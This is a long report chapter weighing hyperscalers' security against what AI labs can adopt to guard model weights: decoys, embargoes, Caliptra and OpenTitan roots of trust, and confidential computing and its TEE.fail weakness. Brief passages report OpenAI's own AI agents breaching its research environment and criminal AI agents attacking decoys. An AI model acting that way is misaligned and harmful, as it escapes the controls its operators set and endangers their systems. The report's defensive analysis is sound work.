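An attacker who probes one address in 10,000 has about an 86 percent chance of hitting at least one of 20,000 decoys, but only about a 0.1 percent chance of hitting one of 13. If the attacker probes a fifth of all addresses, the chance of hitting at least one of 13 decoys rises to about 95 percent. A very large network is therefore most useful against moderately careful attackers, because small networks also detect most attackers who probe widely, and no number of decoys will detect someone who attacks only a single chosen company.

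### What the three companies can see

Microsoft Threat Intelligence draws on the products that offices use every day. Microsoft reports more than 165 trillion security signals a day. The daily count was 65 trillion in 2023 and 78 trillion a year later, with signals coming from billions of Windows devices and from Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service, according to ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day*. Microsoft also reports about 31 million detections of risky account activity on an average day. It employs the equivalent of 35,000 full-time security engineers, although that number covers far more than intelligence work.

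Microsoft counted the signals itself and published its headline figure without defining a signal. The total could grow because Microsoft gained customers or recorded more events per device, without any increase in attacks or in Microsoft's ability to detect them. The figure does show that Microsoft sees sign-ins and devices on a scale no lab could reproduce.

Google's equivalent is the Google Threat Intelligence Group, which joins Mandiant's analysts with a team that had long tracked government-backed attacks on Google's users. When Google began selling a combined intelligence product in May 2024, it said it protected 4 billion devices and 1.5 billion email accounts and that Mandiant handled more than 1,100 investigations a year. *M-Trends 2025* drew on over 450,000 hours of Mandiant investigations. These are also the company's own figures, but an hour of investigation is more informative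 than a signal, because a person has examined a real break-in and reconstructed what happened. Many of Mandiant's clients run their own machines, so Google also learns about attacks on companies that don't use its cloud.

Amazon relies more on decoys. Its network, MadPot, dates from the late 2010s and now consists of tens of thousands of sensors that imitate commonly attacked systems and record nearly 2 billion interactions a day, according to Computertrends. Earlier, when MadPot recorded about 100 million interactions a day, Amazon could classify only about 500,000 of them, or half of one percent, as malicious, SecurityWeek reported. Amazon reported in 2024 that Sonaris had blocked more than 2.5 trillion attempts in a year to find vulnerable services on the servers it rents out. Most were presumably automated scans, and Amazon can't know how many would have led to a break-in.

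Decoys sometimes reveal more than an attacker's address. In May 2023, researchers found that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China, had spied on American infrastructure. Amazon says that information from MadPot, its decoy network, helped it understand the threat and alert affected customers. According to AWS, MadPot also captured requests from criminals' AI agents in October and early November 2026, and these requests included the agents' stored notes on other campaigns. Defenders can use such notes to learn about victims of attacks that the decoys did not record.

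### A Russian campaign in 2025

Amazon's account of an August 2025 campaign by APT29, a group associated with Russia's foreign intelligence service, shows the whole process. The same group, which Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, had earlier broken into Microsoft's own email.

Amazon's analysts found suspicious domain names by searching for servers set up the way APT29 usually sets them up. They traced the domains to ordinary websites that the group had broken into. Code on these sites redirected about a tenth of visitors to a fake version of a security check from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites. Redirecting only some visitors made the attack harder to notice, since a site owner who investigated a complaint would probably see nothing wrong.

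APT29 used the fake page to try to exploit a legitimate Microsoft feature for signing in on devices without keyboards, such as televisions. The device displays a short code, and its owner signs in by entering that code on a phone or laptop. APT29 started such a sign-in for its own device and tried to trick visitors into entering the code, which would have let the group access their Microsoft accounts without their passwords.

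Amazon isolated the rented servers that APT29 was using in Amazon's cloud. It worked with Cloudflare and others to take down the group's domains and shared its findings with Microsoft. The group then moved to another cloud provider and registered new domains, which Amazon continued to track and disrupt.

A lab could not have done most of this. Amazon could act because the attackers were its customers and it had contacts at the other companies whose services they abused. But it is unclear from Amazon's account how many people APT29 had deceived before Amazon intervened. APT29 lost servers and time, but it could still attack and was soon working again.

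### Learning about flaws before the public

Hyperscalers can also learn about a flaw before the public does, by detecting attacks that exploit it, receiving confidential warnings from manufacturers, or doing their own research. The extra time is especially valuable for hardware flaws, which are slow to fix.

AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days* describes how, in 2025, MadPot caught someone exploiting a flaw in Citrix remote-access equipment before the flaw was publicly disclosed. Amazon investigated further and found an attack on a second unknown flaw, in a Cisco product that controls which people and devices can join a company's network. It shared the evidence with Cisco. Amazon's security chief told CyberScoop he had high confidence that one attacker was behind both. This is stronger evidence for the hyperscalers than any daily total, because MadPot's decoys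 led Amazon to a flaw in a system that guards companies' internal networks.

A less clear case, from October 2026, involved PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the PHP programming language that could let an attacker take over a website's server without a password. The developers planned to publish the flaws and their fixes on October 21. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reported that MadPot had recorded an attempt to exploit them on October 17. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws or whether the attempt would have worked on a real server. It announced the attempt only after the fixes were out. It is unclear whether Amazon recognized the attack that day, which would have given it four extra days to defend its customers, or found it later in old records.

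OffSeq, a security firm much smaller than Amazon, runs 13 main decoys and some others for its clients. Its *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the firm received requests resembling one form of the attack about 16 hours before the patch. By then, word of the flaws had started to leak, and more attackers were probably trying them. Amazon's larger network had recorded an attempt about three days earlier, but a lab could easily afford a set of decoys like OffSeq's.

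Manufacturers usually share information about an unpublished flaw under an embargo, in which recipients agree to keep it secret until a set date while they prepare fixes. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* explains that embargo lists give downstream companies enough notice to have protections ready when the patch appears. The system isn't legally binding and depends on trust, so manufacturers have a reason to keep the lists short.

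The best-known example is Meltdown and Spectre, a set of flaws in how processors work ahead to save time. They could let a program read memory that should have been off limits, so one customer on a shared cloud server could have read another's secrets. Jann Horn of Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws, reported them to Intel, AMD and Arm on June 1, 2017, and academic researchers found them independently. The companies planned to announce them on January 9, 2018, but published on January 3 after reporters and outside programmers began to work out what was happening.

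Google, Microsoft and Amazon all knew before the announcement. On the day it came, Amazon said that all but a small single-digit percentage of its rented servers were already protected. Microsoft had also updated most of Azure, and it brought forward restarts planned for the following week.

Smaller cloud companies were much less prepared. Samsung's cloud provider, Joyent, was still catching up weeks later, and DigitalOcean complained that Intel's embargo had limited its ability to assess the problem. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had received no warning. Intel told Congress that it had not notified the US government's computer emergency team before the news became public. Most of those warned were companies whose help Intel needed to fix the problem or that bought a great many processors.

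Google has continued to find flaws in processors. In July 2023, Google researcher Tavis Ormandy disclosed Zenbleed, a flaw in some AMD processors that leaked data from other programs on the same machine. That November, Google disclosed Reptar, which let a customer's virtual machine crash the Intel server it was running on.

EntrySign, a flaw in AMD processors that Google disclosed in February 2025, matters more for firmware. Processors contain microcode, low-level instructions that the manufacturer can update, and an AMD processor should accept only microcode that AMD has signed. Google's researchers found that AMD had used an unsuitable hash function in the signature check, which let them write their own microcode and make the processor accept it as genuine. An attacker would first need administrator access to the server, which a dishonest cloud employee would have. AMD's confidential computing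 is meant to protect against such an employee, but altered microcode could defeat that protection.

Google discovered the EntrySign flaw and reported it to AMD in September 2024. AMD gave its customers a fix under embargo in December, and the public learned of the flaw seven weeks later. By then, Google had known about it for more than four months.

A lab that rents servers benefits from this early knowledge automatically, while a lab that runs its own has to get onto the embargo lists or wait for the announcement. But the 2018 example may overstate the disadvantage, because Meltdown and Spectre were most dangerous on servers shared between unrelated customers, and a training cluster normally runs only one lab's software. Frontier labs now also buy or lease enormous quantities of chips, so chipmakers have good commercial reasons to warn them.

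Labs are also starting to find flaws themselves. Calif, a small security company, reported the central problem behind PHP2Shell to PHP's developers on August 11, 2026, and OpenAI independently traced it to the same cause, according to Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos*. Wiz, a security company that belongs to Google's cloud business, began its own investigation only on August 19. In this case, a frontier lab knew about the flaw about two months before the public did. Finding flaws in PHP doesn't guarantee that OpenAI will hear early about a flaw in a BMC or an accelerator, but it gives OpenAI findings to offer in exchange for such news.

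### Responding across a whole fleet

Google's published incident procedures borrow from the way fire services organize large emergencies. Engineers are on call at all hours. Whoever receives an alert judges how serious it is and, if necessary, calls in an incident commander. The commander assembles a team that may include forensic investigators, engineers who built the affected product, lawyers and people who inform customers. Only one group changes the affected systems, so that engineers don't undo each other's work or destroy evidence.

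An incident response team needs the authority to take actions that may disrupt service. Isolating a server can stop a customer's business, and revoking a credential can shut out thousands of healthy machines. But if an engineer has to wake an executive before isolating one server, the attacker gains time. The solution is to decide in advance who may take which actions. Automated systems can remove a single suspect machine, as Google's and Amazon's do when a server starts with the wrong firmware, while a decision to disconnect a whole data center needs someone more senior. The companies publish little about how they divide this authority or how quickly they act in practice.

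That speed matters more now that attackers use AI agents. In the AWS study, a visitor to one decoy stole planted cloud credentials, tested them within ten seconds and carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026). AWS concluded, with moderate confidence, that the visitor was an autonomous agent. Few on-call engineers could read an alert and understand the problem in that time, so the initial block has to be automatic.

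After isolating a server or finding a flaw in it, the provider still has to serve the customers who were using it. Google can often move a running virtual machine to another server. Its software copies the machine's memory across, pauses the machine briefly, copies whatever has changed and resumes the machine on the new server. Google used this method to protect its servers against Meltdown and Spectre without making customers restart their virtual machines. The method requires spare servers, and hyperscalers have plenty.

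This advantage mostly disappears for AI training. Google's cloud has required virtual machines with GPUs to stop for such maintenance, because the contents of a GPU can't be moved in the same way. A training job also runs across thousands of machines, so removing one can interrupt them all until a replacement joins and the job restarts from its last checkpoint. Labs get plenty of practice at replacing machines, since hardware in large clusters fails every day, but less at preserving a failed machine as evidence. An engineer who wants the job running again will naturally wipe or replace a faulty server, while an investigator would want to copy its firmware first.

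Hyperscalers also rehearse for emergencies. Since 2006, Google has run regular company-wide exercises in which engineers disable real systems or pretend that an earthquake has cut off headquarters. These exercises tend to uncover mundane problems, such as an emergency procedure that depends on a system that is down. A lab can copy the method, but it will have fewer real emergencies to learn from and fewer people to cover nights and weekends. However, each emergency will be simpler, because the lab has far fewer systems and no outside customers on its training machines.

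### Whether any of this would reveal an attack on a training cluster

Most of what the hyperscalers see concerns office accounts and internet-facing services. Tricking employees and using valid accounts together made up 73.3 percent of the attempts to gain initial access in Microsoft's 2026 report, according to InfoCom's *Η AI επιταχύνει τις κυβερνοεπιθέσεις και αυξάνει την πίεση στις επιχειρήσεις* (2026). Attackers got in through phishing in 23 percent of the break-ins that Microsoft's responders investigated and by attacking public-facing applications in 24 percent, according to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026).

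The figures about AI systems have little to do with training either. According to a summary from Microsoft, four techniques accounted for about 90 percent of the attacks the company recorded on AI workloads in Azure. Planting malicious links made up 52 percent, attempts to get a model to break its rules 16 percent, abuse of agents and their tools 12 percent, and abuse of accounts and credentials 10 percent. Only the last is obviously connected to stealing a model's weights.

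Amazon's decoys recorded about 6.2 million attempts to exploit known flaws in widely used AI software in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 680,000 in the first. The attacks targeted systems open to the internet, such as servers running a model for users and servers that connect AI agents to outside tools. The attackers probably wanted cloud passwords and free computing power. This threat applies to the servers a lab uses to offer models to the public, but a well-designed training cluster has no public address for attackers to scan.

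Even so, a provider's view of office accounts is relevant to training clusters, because an attacker may start with an office account. Microsoft's responders say intruders commonly take over an employee's account, find credentials that software uses, such as API keys, and use them to reach more systems. An intruder at a lab could reach the account of an administrator who can log in to the cluster in the same way. A provider that recognizes the phishing email or the strange sign-in can stop the attack before it reaches the weights.

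That protection comes with the email and sign-in service, though, not the data center, so a lab that uses Microsoft's or Google's office software gets much of it wherever its training machines are. If the lab moves its weights from a rented cluster to one it runs itself, Microsoft can still see a suspicious sign-in to an employee's account. But the lab loses the provider's view of the cluster's network and cloud accounts, along with automatic blocks such as those from Sonaris.

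Decoys and mail filters would be almost useless against an implant in a replacement network card or an engineer who copies a checkpoint for money, since neither needs to use the public internet until the weights leave. A hyperscaler might recognize an implant it had already found elsewhere in its fleet, but a state that has spent years developing one has strong reason to use it on only a few targets, so the hyperscaler is unlikely to have seen it before.

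A hyperscaler may see less than the lab does inside the cluster. AWS built Nitro so that its staff can't read a customer's memory, which also keeps them from watching what programs do there. The lab knows which machines should be exchanging data, when a checkpoint is due and who has a reason to read it. Training is repetitive enough that a server sending several hundred gigabytes to an unfamiliar address should stand out, and the lab is in the best position to notice. A hyperscaler is more likely to know who has been using the address.

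## The case that a lab can buy or adopt the same protections

A lab that opens a data center today can reuse much of the hyperscalers' security work, because Google and Microsoft have published or sold it. Microsoft gave its Cerberus design to the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares hardware designs, in 2017. In 2022, Azure's technology chief, Mark Russinovich, announced two more contributions. Hydra is a more secure BMC that Microsoft designed with the chipmaker Nuvoton. Kirkland, which needs only new firmware, protects the connection between a server's processor and its security chip, where an attacker with physical access might otherwise read secrets. Labs also buy from many of the same suppliers as the hyperscalers, so a feature that Microsoft demands from a chipmaker can reach everyone who buys the chip.

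A lab's own data center should also be simpler to defend than a public cloud. It opens with new machines, so the lab can decline to buy any part that lacks a root of trust, while a hyperscaler has to keep servers of many ages running. With fewer server models, the lab also has a shorter list of approved firmware measurements to maintain. Suppose a hypothetical hyperscaler runs 40 server models, each with 12 components that have their own firmware, and accepts three versions of each component's firmware. Its list has 40 × 12 × 3 = 1,440 entries. A lab with three such models and two accepted versions needs only 3 × 12 × 2 = 72, which a small team could plausibly check by hand.

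The lab is also the only tenant, so no earlier customer can have left malicious code in the firmware. If a serious flaw appears, the lab can stop a whole cluster for an update and lose only its own training time, while a cloud company has to consider thousands of customers.

The claim that labs use few types of hardware is weaker for the largest labs. Anthropic leases racks of Google's TPUs and rents Nvidia chips, and AMD named both Anthropic and OpenAI as adopters of Helios, its new rack of AI servers, DataCentreNews UK reported. Each supplier has its own firmware, signing keys and update schedule. The security team has to understand all of them, even if a single building has only one kind of accelerator.

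### Caliptra, a root of trust inside the chip

Caliptra is probably the most important of the shared designs for AI data centers, because it puts a root of trust inside the processor or accelerator. Titan and Cerberus sit elsewhere on the server's board, so a skilled attacker with physical access can interfere with the wires that connect them to the processor. *Caliptra*, the specification maintained by the open-source chip group CHIPS Alliance, describes a block of circuits and firmware that a chipmaker copies into its own product. The block has its own small processor, which the rest of the chip can't tamper with.

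Each chip with Caliptra builds up its identity in four steps:

1. **In the factory**, the chip receives a random secret, which it stores in scrambled form in fuses that nobody can reset. Only Caliptra's hardware can unscramble the secret, and it does so each time the power comes on. Caliptra derives a key from the secret, and the chipmaker signs a certificate for that key.
2. **On delivery**, the new owner can have the chip burn extra random data into other fuses. The chip then derives a second identity from the factory secret and the new data together.
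3. **At each start**, Caliptra's unchangeable code hashes the first firmware program and mixes the hash into the secret behind the second identity. It derives a new key from the result.
4. **The first program** then does the same for Caliptra's main firmware.

In simplified form, with s₀ as the secret behind the second identity:

s₁ = M(s₀, H(first program), security state)

s₂ = M(s₁, H(main firmware))

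H is again a hash function, and M is a one-way function that mixes its inputs. The "security state" includes whether someone has opened the chip for debugging. If an attacker alters the first program, s₁ changes, and so do s₂ and the keys that the chip derives from them. The chip can still sign reports, but its certificates contain the wrong measurements, and it can't use the keys of a chip running the original program.

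The second step protects against an attacker in the supply chain who copies an accelerator's factory secret before delivery and could later use it to impersonate that accelerator. Once the owner adds its own random data, the stolen secret is no longer enough to impersonate it. Each chip has room for only two such additions, so a second-hand buyer may find both already used.

Caliptra also gives the owner some control over updates. Its firmware needs signatures from both the chipmaker and the owner, and if the owner's key is recorded in the fuses, Caliptra won't start firmware without the owner's signature. A lab could therefore test a chipmaker's update before allowing it to run. Caliptra can also block old versions of its firmware once someone has revoked them, which would stop an attack like the one with the genuine but flawed version 6.

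How much Caliptra controls beyond its own firmware depends on how the chipmaker uses it. In *passive mode*, the chip's other start-up code measures each program and sends the result to Caliptra, which stores and signs it. If that code sends a false measurement, Caliptra still signs it. The specification lists this as a threat but gives no countermeasure. In *subsystem mode*, introduced in version 2.0, Caliptra checks the chip's other firmware itself and controls whether it can run. A buyer would want to know which mode a product uses, since both count as having Caliptra.

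The chipmaker also remains responsible for the physical design. Caliptra's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip's package. Protections are strongly recommended, but not required, against attackers who disturb the chip's power supply or measure its electrical activity. Two products with identical Caliptra code could therefore differ in how well they resist physical attacks.

### The work Caliptra leaves to the owner

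Defenders of the hyperscalers reply that a component's measurement reports protect nothing until someone sets a policy and acts on them. This is a fair objection to Caliptra, whose specification leaves several such jobs to the owner.

When a chip arrives, the lab has to register its second identity and check all later reports against it. An attacker who has already stolen the factory secret could submit a forged identity in the chip's place during registration, so the lab needs a registration process that nobody can intercept remotely. Caliptra has no general service for revoking a second identity. The lab must keep its own list of accepted devices or revoke a certificate further up the chain, which could also cut off uncompromised chips.

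The tools for this work are still incomplete. In its program for an OCP summit in October, CHIPS Alliance (2026) reported that data center operators had needed a separate arrangement with each manufacturer to install their own certificates on hardware. Engineers from Google and AMD were due to present a common method, which Caliptra was expected to adopt. Another talk concerned the BMC, whose firmware ships as one large signed file. Attestation shows an operator that the file differs from the approved one, but not which program inside it changed.

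Even so, a lab with 72 entries on its list needs a much smaller system than Google's. It could start with a simple rule, such as releasing the key to a model's weights only to registered machines whose reports match the list. Keeping the rule in force is harder when thousands of accelerators sit idle because somebody forgot to add a new firmware version to the list.

### Version 2.1 and who controls the design

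The first version of Caliptra handled identity and measurement. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, Microsoft, 2025) describes version 2.1, released in October 2025, as a complete security subsystem. If a chip's own copy of its firmware is damaged, the subsystem can start the chip by loading a good copy from elsewhere on the board. It supports transferring ownership of a chip, so that a new owner can approve the code. It also includes encryption and signatures meant to withstand quantum computers, in case an attacker records traffic today and decrypts it years later.

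The other main addition, called L.O.C.K., is for storage drives that encrypt their own contents. It keeps the encryption keys in hardware isolated from the drive's firmware, and the drive can prove that it has erased them. This matters for training clusters because they often save copies of the weights to storage. Microsoft and Google developed L.O.C.K. with the drive makers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm, according to CHIPS Alliance (2025). A lab benefits only once it buys drives that include the feature.

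Anyone can read the Caliptra design, contribute to it and build it into a chip. A committee of the four founding companies, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, settles major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, according to a CHIPS Alliance presentation. OpenAI and Anthropic have no vote. The committee also decides who may use the Caliptra name. A lab that wanted a feature the founders opposed could still build its own version, but it would lose the benefit of using the same design as everyone else.

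Caliptra has had more public outside review than Titan or Nitro. Microsoft paid NCC Group to assess version 0.9 in August and September 2023. The reviewers looked for ways to bypass the firmware checks, leak the chip's secrets or drop a measurement undetected. They found 26 vulnerabilities, which Caliptra's developers addressed before NCC Group published the report.

Finding 26 vulnerabilities reflects well on the process, since the developers could fix them before chipmakers began production. But the assessment covered a version from before the first full release, and versions 2.0 and 2.1 added much new code and circuitry. Bryankel wrote that independent firms mathematically check properties of each release and that the developers publish their tests and results. Those later checks are more relevant to a buyer today, but they still apply to the design and can't establish that a particular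 factory made the chip correctly.

### Which products contain it

In 2022, engineers close to the project expected Caliptra to spread quickly. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* reported that Google and Microsoft were aiming to put it in their own chips in 2024, with AMD soon after. It also seemed clear to SemiAnalysis that Google and Microsoft would require it in every processor, network chip and storage controller they bought for their data centers. Such a rule would help labs a lot, because suppliers would have to build Caliptra into their chips anyway.

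Public evidence of adoption since then falls short of that forecast. Google lists Caliptra among the open-source projects it uses in its Titanium hardware, as a root of trust inside chips, but does not say which chips. Bryankel claimed "broad adoption" in 2025 without naming a product. AMD helped found the project, but when AMD (2026) launched its MI400 accelerators, it advertised secure boot and "hardware-based protections" without mentioning Caliptra.

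A lab might buy a server control chip from Axiado. Axiado says the chip includes Caliptra and that it has shown the chip working with two generations of AMD's EPYC server processors. The chip is a controller for the server, so it wouldn't put Caliptra inside the accelerators.

Suppliers may well have shipped Caliptra without advertising it, since few customers choose a processor for its root of trust. But a lab can't assume that an accelerator contains Caliptra just because its maker sits on the committee. The lab would have to ask for Caliptra in the contract, specify the mode and version, and check the certificates when the first machines arrive.

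### OpenTitan, from laptops to servers

OpenTitan is an open design for a complete security chip that can sit on a server's board, as Titan does. Google and its partners worked on it for seven years, and lowRISC, a nonprofit, now maintains it. Google announced in March 2026 that Nuvoton was manufacturing the first chip and that Chromebooks containing it were on sale (*OpenTitan shipping in production*, 2026).

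At that point, Google was still preparing the chip for its data centers and expected to deploy it there later in 2026. lowRISC's *OpenTitan Ships in Chromebooks* gave the same schedule. Google's documentation on Titanium already lists OpenTitan as part of its Titan chips, but this may refer to parts of the design rather than the Nuvoton chip. Shipping in laptops shows that a factory can make the chip in quantity, but it is much weaker evidence that the chip is ready for a fleet of servers, where it has to work with many kinds of board and survive years of updates.

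Still, this is the closest a hyperscaler has come to handing over its own root of trust. A lab can buy the chip from a commercial partner or pay a factory to make it, and can inspect the design either way. It can also take ownership of the chip by installing its own keys, so the manufacturer doesn't have to sign each update. A lab that controls the design of its racks, as OpenAI does at its Texas site, would then have one fewer company to trust.

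Google reports that more than 40,000 tests run on the OpenTitan design every night, covering over 90 percent of its functions and code. Such tests catch mistakes in the logic, but a finished chip can also leak secrets through its power use or malfunction when someone disturbs it. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes work by Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, with Google and lowRISC to find such vulnerabilities in the physical chip and ways to harden it. Google doesn't offer outsiders a comparable look at the original Titan.

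OpenTitan has also moved toward designs that go inside larger chips. It says the chip company Rivos announced in October 2025 that it had sent such a design to a factory. Caliptra's developers are reusing some of OpenTitan's circuits, so the two projects now share some code and may share some flaws.

### Public reviews and a checklist for buyers

A lab that buys finished servers can't inspect every component itself, but it can rely on reviews done under OCP's S.A.F.E. program, which began in 2023. The manufacturer hires an OCP-approved reviewer to examine its firmware or hardware, and a short report becomes public. NCC Group, which helped design the program, reviewed Caliptra under it. Manufacturers have an interest in choosing a lenient reviewer, but the public report at least lets customers see what the reviewer examined and which problems remained.

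S.A.F.E. had a large gap, because it set no pass mark. A report confirmed that a competent review had taken place, and each buyer had to decide which features a secure device needed. In January 2026, OCP filled that gap with S.O.L.I.D., a list of requirements for different kinds of equipment. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, an article that promotes a S.A.F.E. review service from the test company Keysight, gives several examples:

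- Manufacturers must sign production firmware with a method that resists quantum computers.
- Devices must block a return to old firmware.
- A root of trust must measure the firmware and make the result available in a standard format.
- System memory must support hardware encryption.
- Servers need a dedicated root of trust, preferably Caliptra.

Accelerators have to meet the general requirements plus those for system memory and the root of trust. The additional rules for whole platforms, which include the preference for Caliptra, apply to an accelerator only if it is a standalone device. The requirements are not strict, because the reviewer can record why a product that misses one is secure anyway.

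For a lab, the main benefit is in purchasing. A hyperscaler can expect suppliers to respond seriously to its own long list of security demands. A smaller customer can now write "S.O.L.I.D. version 1.0, with a S.A.F.E. review" into a contract, asking for work the supplier may already do for others. This partly addresses the concern that only the largest buyers can influence manufacturers.

Products will take time to meet S.O.L.I.D.'s requirements. It requires version 1.5 or later of SPDM, the standard that devices use to send each other their measurements. In August 2026, CHIPS Alliance still described features that its members hoped to include in version 1.5. Most hardware that a lab orders now was designed before S.O.L.I.D. existed. The lab could use S.O.L.I.D. to compare those products, but may find few that meet every requirement.

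### Protecting weights while accelerators use them

A lab can also buy hardware with confidential computing, which hides data from whoever administers the machine. In its own data center, the lab could use this to protect model weights from its administrators and from contractors who maintain the building.

Earlier versions were a poor fit for large models, whose weights are spread across many accelerators that constantly exchange data. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that works as one machine, is supposed to solve this. When Nvidia announced it in January 2026, VentureBeat reported that it encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nvidia says the platform is now in full production, and The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the first labs to receive it.

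A training job can use hundreds of racks, so the lab also has to protect traffic between them. Nvidia says its DOCA software can encrypt that traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. The article also lists cloud companies that are adopting Nvidia's confidential computing, including Microsoft and specialists such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale. Anthropic has commitments for Nvidia chips from Lambda and Nscale, so it could ask both for confidential computing before its own sites are ready.

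AMD offers something broadly similar. It says its MI400 accelerators encrypt the links between GPUs, and Helios, the rack that contains them, is in production. AMD also named confidential computing among its main themes at a chip conference in August, but ServeTheHome's detailed account of the talk, *AMD MI400 GPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), has no further information about it.

Both companies are describing their own products. After buying the hardware, the lab still has to turn the protection on, check each machine's report, and release the weights only to machines that pass. It may resist doing so if the encryption slows training or makes faults harder to diagnose.

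### What an attacker with physical access can do

Research in 2025 exposed a serious limit of confidential computing. Two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, broke it on servers with an older type of memory. In October, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, which works on servers with current memory. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker with physical access to a machine can use it to extract the secret keys behind Intel's and AMD's latest protections. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, noted that the attack is cheap and not very complex, but that the attacker must also have taken over the machine's operating system.

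The researchers also used the stolen keys to pass Nvidia's accelerator checks, which depended on the Intel or AMD processor, while running AI workloads with no protection. A lab that relied on those checks might send its weights to a machine where anyone in control could read them.

Neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix, according to SC Media. Intel (2025) repeated that its product is not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. Customers may find that surprising, since a main reason to use confidential computing is to avoid trusting the company that houses the machine.

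These results don't show whether the newest racks are vulnerable. Vera Rubin uses Nvidia's own processors, which the published attack didn't cover, and Helios uses a new generation of AMD's EPYC processors. Until independent researchers have tested both racks, a lab would be unwise to rely on their confidential computing in place of locks and guards.

The research weakens the argument that a lab can catch up by renting machines anywhere and relying on encryption to protect it from an untrustworthy landlord. But it also weakens a hyperscaler's promise that encryption protects customers from the hyperscaler itself. A lab that runs its own site can at least decide who enters the server halls, if its contract with the landlord allows that. It can also accept reports only from registered machines that it knows are in its own building, so a key stolen from another server is useless.

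### Security services for hire

Labs can also buy some of the hyperscalers' knowledge about attackers. A *threat intelligence feed* gives customers the addresses, website names and malicious files that attackers are using, along with reports on the attackers' habits. Google sells its intelligence separately from its cloud, so a lab can get it without renting Google's servers. The lab then has to connect the feed to its own network equipment and decide how to respond to each match.

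An *incident-response retainer* is a contract, signed in advance, that gives a company access to outside investigators after a security incident. With one, a lab doesn't have to employ dozens of forensic specialists for emergencies that may come once a year. The investigators will have seen many more break-ins than the lab's staff, but they are less likely to have examined a large cluster of accelerators. The lab would still need people who can tell them what normal activity there looks like. Hiring Mandiant would also let employees of Google, a competitor, into the lab's systems during a crisis.

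*Firmware monitoring* software lists the components in each server and compares their firmware versions with known good copies. It is most useful for finding machines that missed an update. Whether it can also detect implants, as a vendor may claim, depends on how it gets its data. If it requests a copy of a network card's firmware from the card itself, malicious firmware can return a clean copy. A signed measurement from a root of trust is much harder to fake. The software and the root of trust therefore complement each other, but a lab still needs staff to remove suspect servers from the cluster.

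Labs can also pay security companies to simulate attacks on them. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) says that the company has hired SpecterOps to run continuous simulated attacks on its office, cloud and production systems. It also says that OpenAI found a phishing campaign aimed at its employees and shared the attackers' methods with other AI labs. Such sharing could partly make up for the small number of attacks each lab sees. The attackers who most want model weights are likely to try several labs, so another lab's warning may be more relevant to OpenAI than millions of automated scans of Amazon's decoys.

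OpenAI also says it has its own threat intelligence and insider-risk programs (ITPro, *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*), but it doesn't publish enough about them to compare them with Google's or Microsoft's.

### OpenAI's six measures, and what followed

OpenAI set out what it wanted from secure AI infrastructure early on. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) called for six measures:

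1. **Trusted computing for accelerators.** Weights should stay encrypted until they reach a GPU, and only GPUs that belong to authorized parties should be able to decrypt them.
2. **Isolation of networks and tenants.** Sensitive systems should be able to work without the internet, and the cloud provider's own engineers should have no unauthorized access to weights.
3. **Better physical and operational security.** OpenAI wanted guards, constant monitoring and two-person rules, and proposed research into remote switches that could isolate a data center or wipe its data.
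4. **Audits designed for AI.** Infrastructure providers should meet standards that cover AI's particular risks.
5. **AI for defense.** Models should help security staff analyze more data than people can read.
6. **Resilience and research.** Controls should overlap, so that the failure of one doesn't expose the weights, and researchers should keep trying to break them.

The first measure has progressed the most. In 2024, confidential computing for GPUs was just reaching the market, and OpenAI warned that it would probably have flaws. TEE.fail later confirmed that it did. Labs can now buy racks that encrypt data moving between dozens of accelerators. OpenAI has advertised for an architect to match hardware to its trusted-computing requirements, and it plans to deploy its own chip by the end of 2026.

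A month later, OpenAI described how it isolated and protected its research systems, which ran on Azure. Several people had to approve access to unreleased weights, and the systems restricted outgoing traffic, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. A lab can build these controls at any site. Isolation was the right goal, but two years later OpenAI still had not secured the environment against its own software. In July 2026, its AI agents broke through its research infrastructure by combining several weaknesses, including unknown flaws and leaked credentials, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*.

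Labs have shown less progress on the physical measures. In 2025, OpenAI promised access controls, monitoring and attention to the hardware supply chain at Stargate, its data center program, but gave no details that an outsider could check. It hasn't said whether any site has the kind of remote switch it proposed. The existing hardware reviews came from OCP, and S.O.L.I.D. covers data center equipment in general, so the AI-specific audits also remain largely undeveloped.

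OpenAI has gone further with the last two measures, which depend least on suppliers. By March 2025, it was using AI agents to help detect attacks, had funded 28 outside research projects, and had raised its top reward for reporting a flaw from $20,000 to $100,000. A lab can start programs like these within months, but it has to wait for a manufacturer to sell encrypted accelerators or a chip with Caliptra. Once it has them, it also needs staff who check the reports every day and have the authority to take a machine out of a training run.

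## The case that neither model withstands a determined state

A lab could buy or copy every protection that a hyperscaler uses and still lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service. People who hold this view think matching the hyperscalers is too low a bar, because hyperscalers built their security for a different job. A public cloud makes money by letting many customers share machines cheaply, so much of its security separates customers from one another, and the provider can often limit a breach to a few of them. A frontier training cluster serves one customer and holds one main asset, the model weights, which an attacker needs to copy only once.

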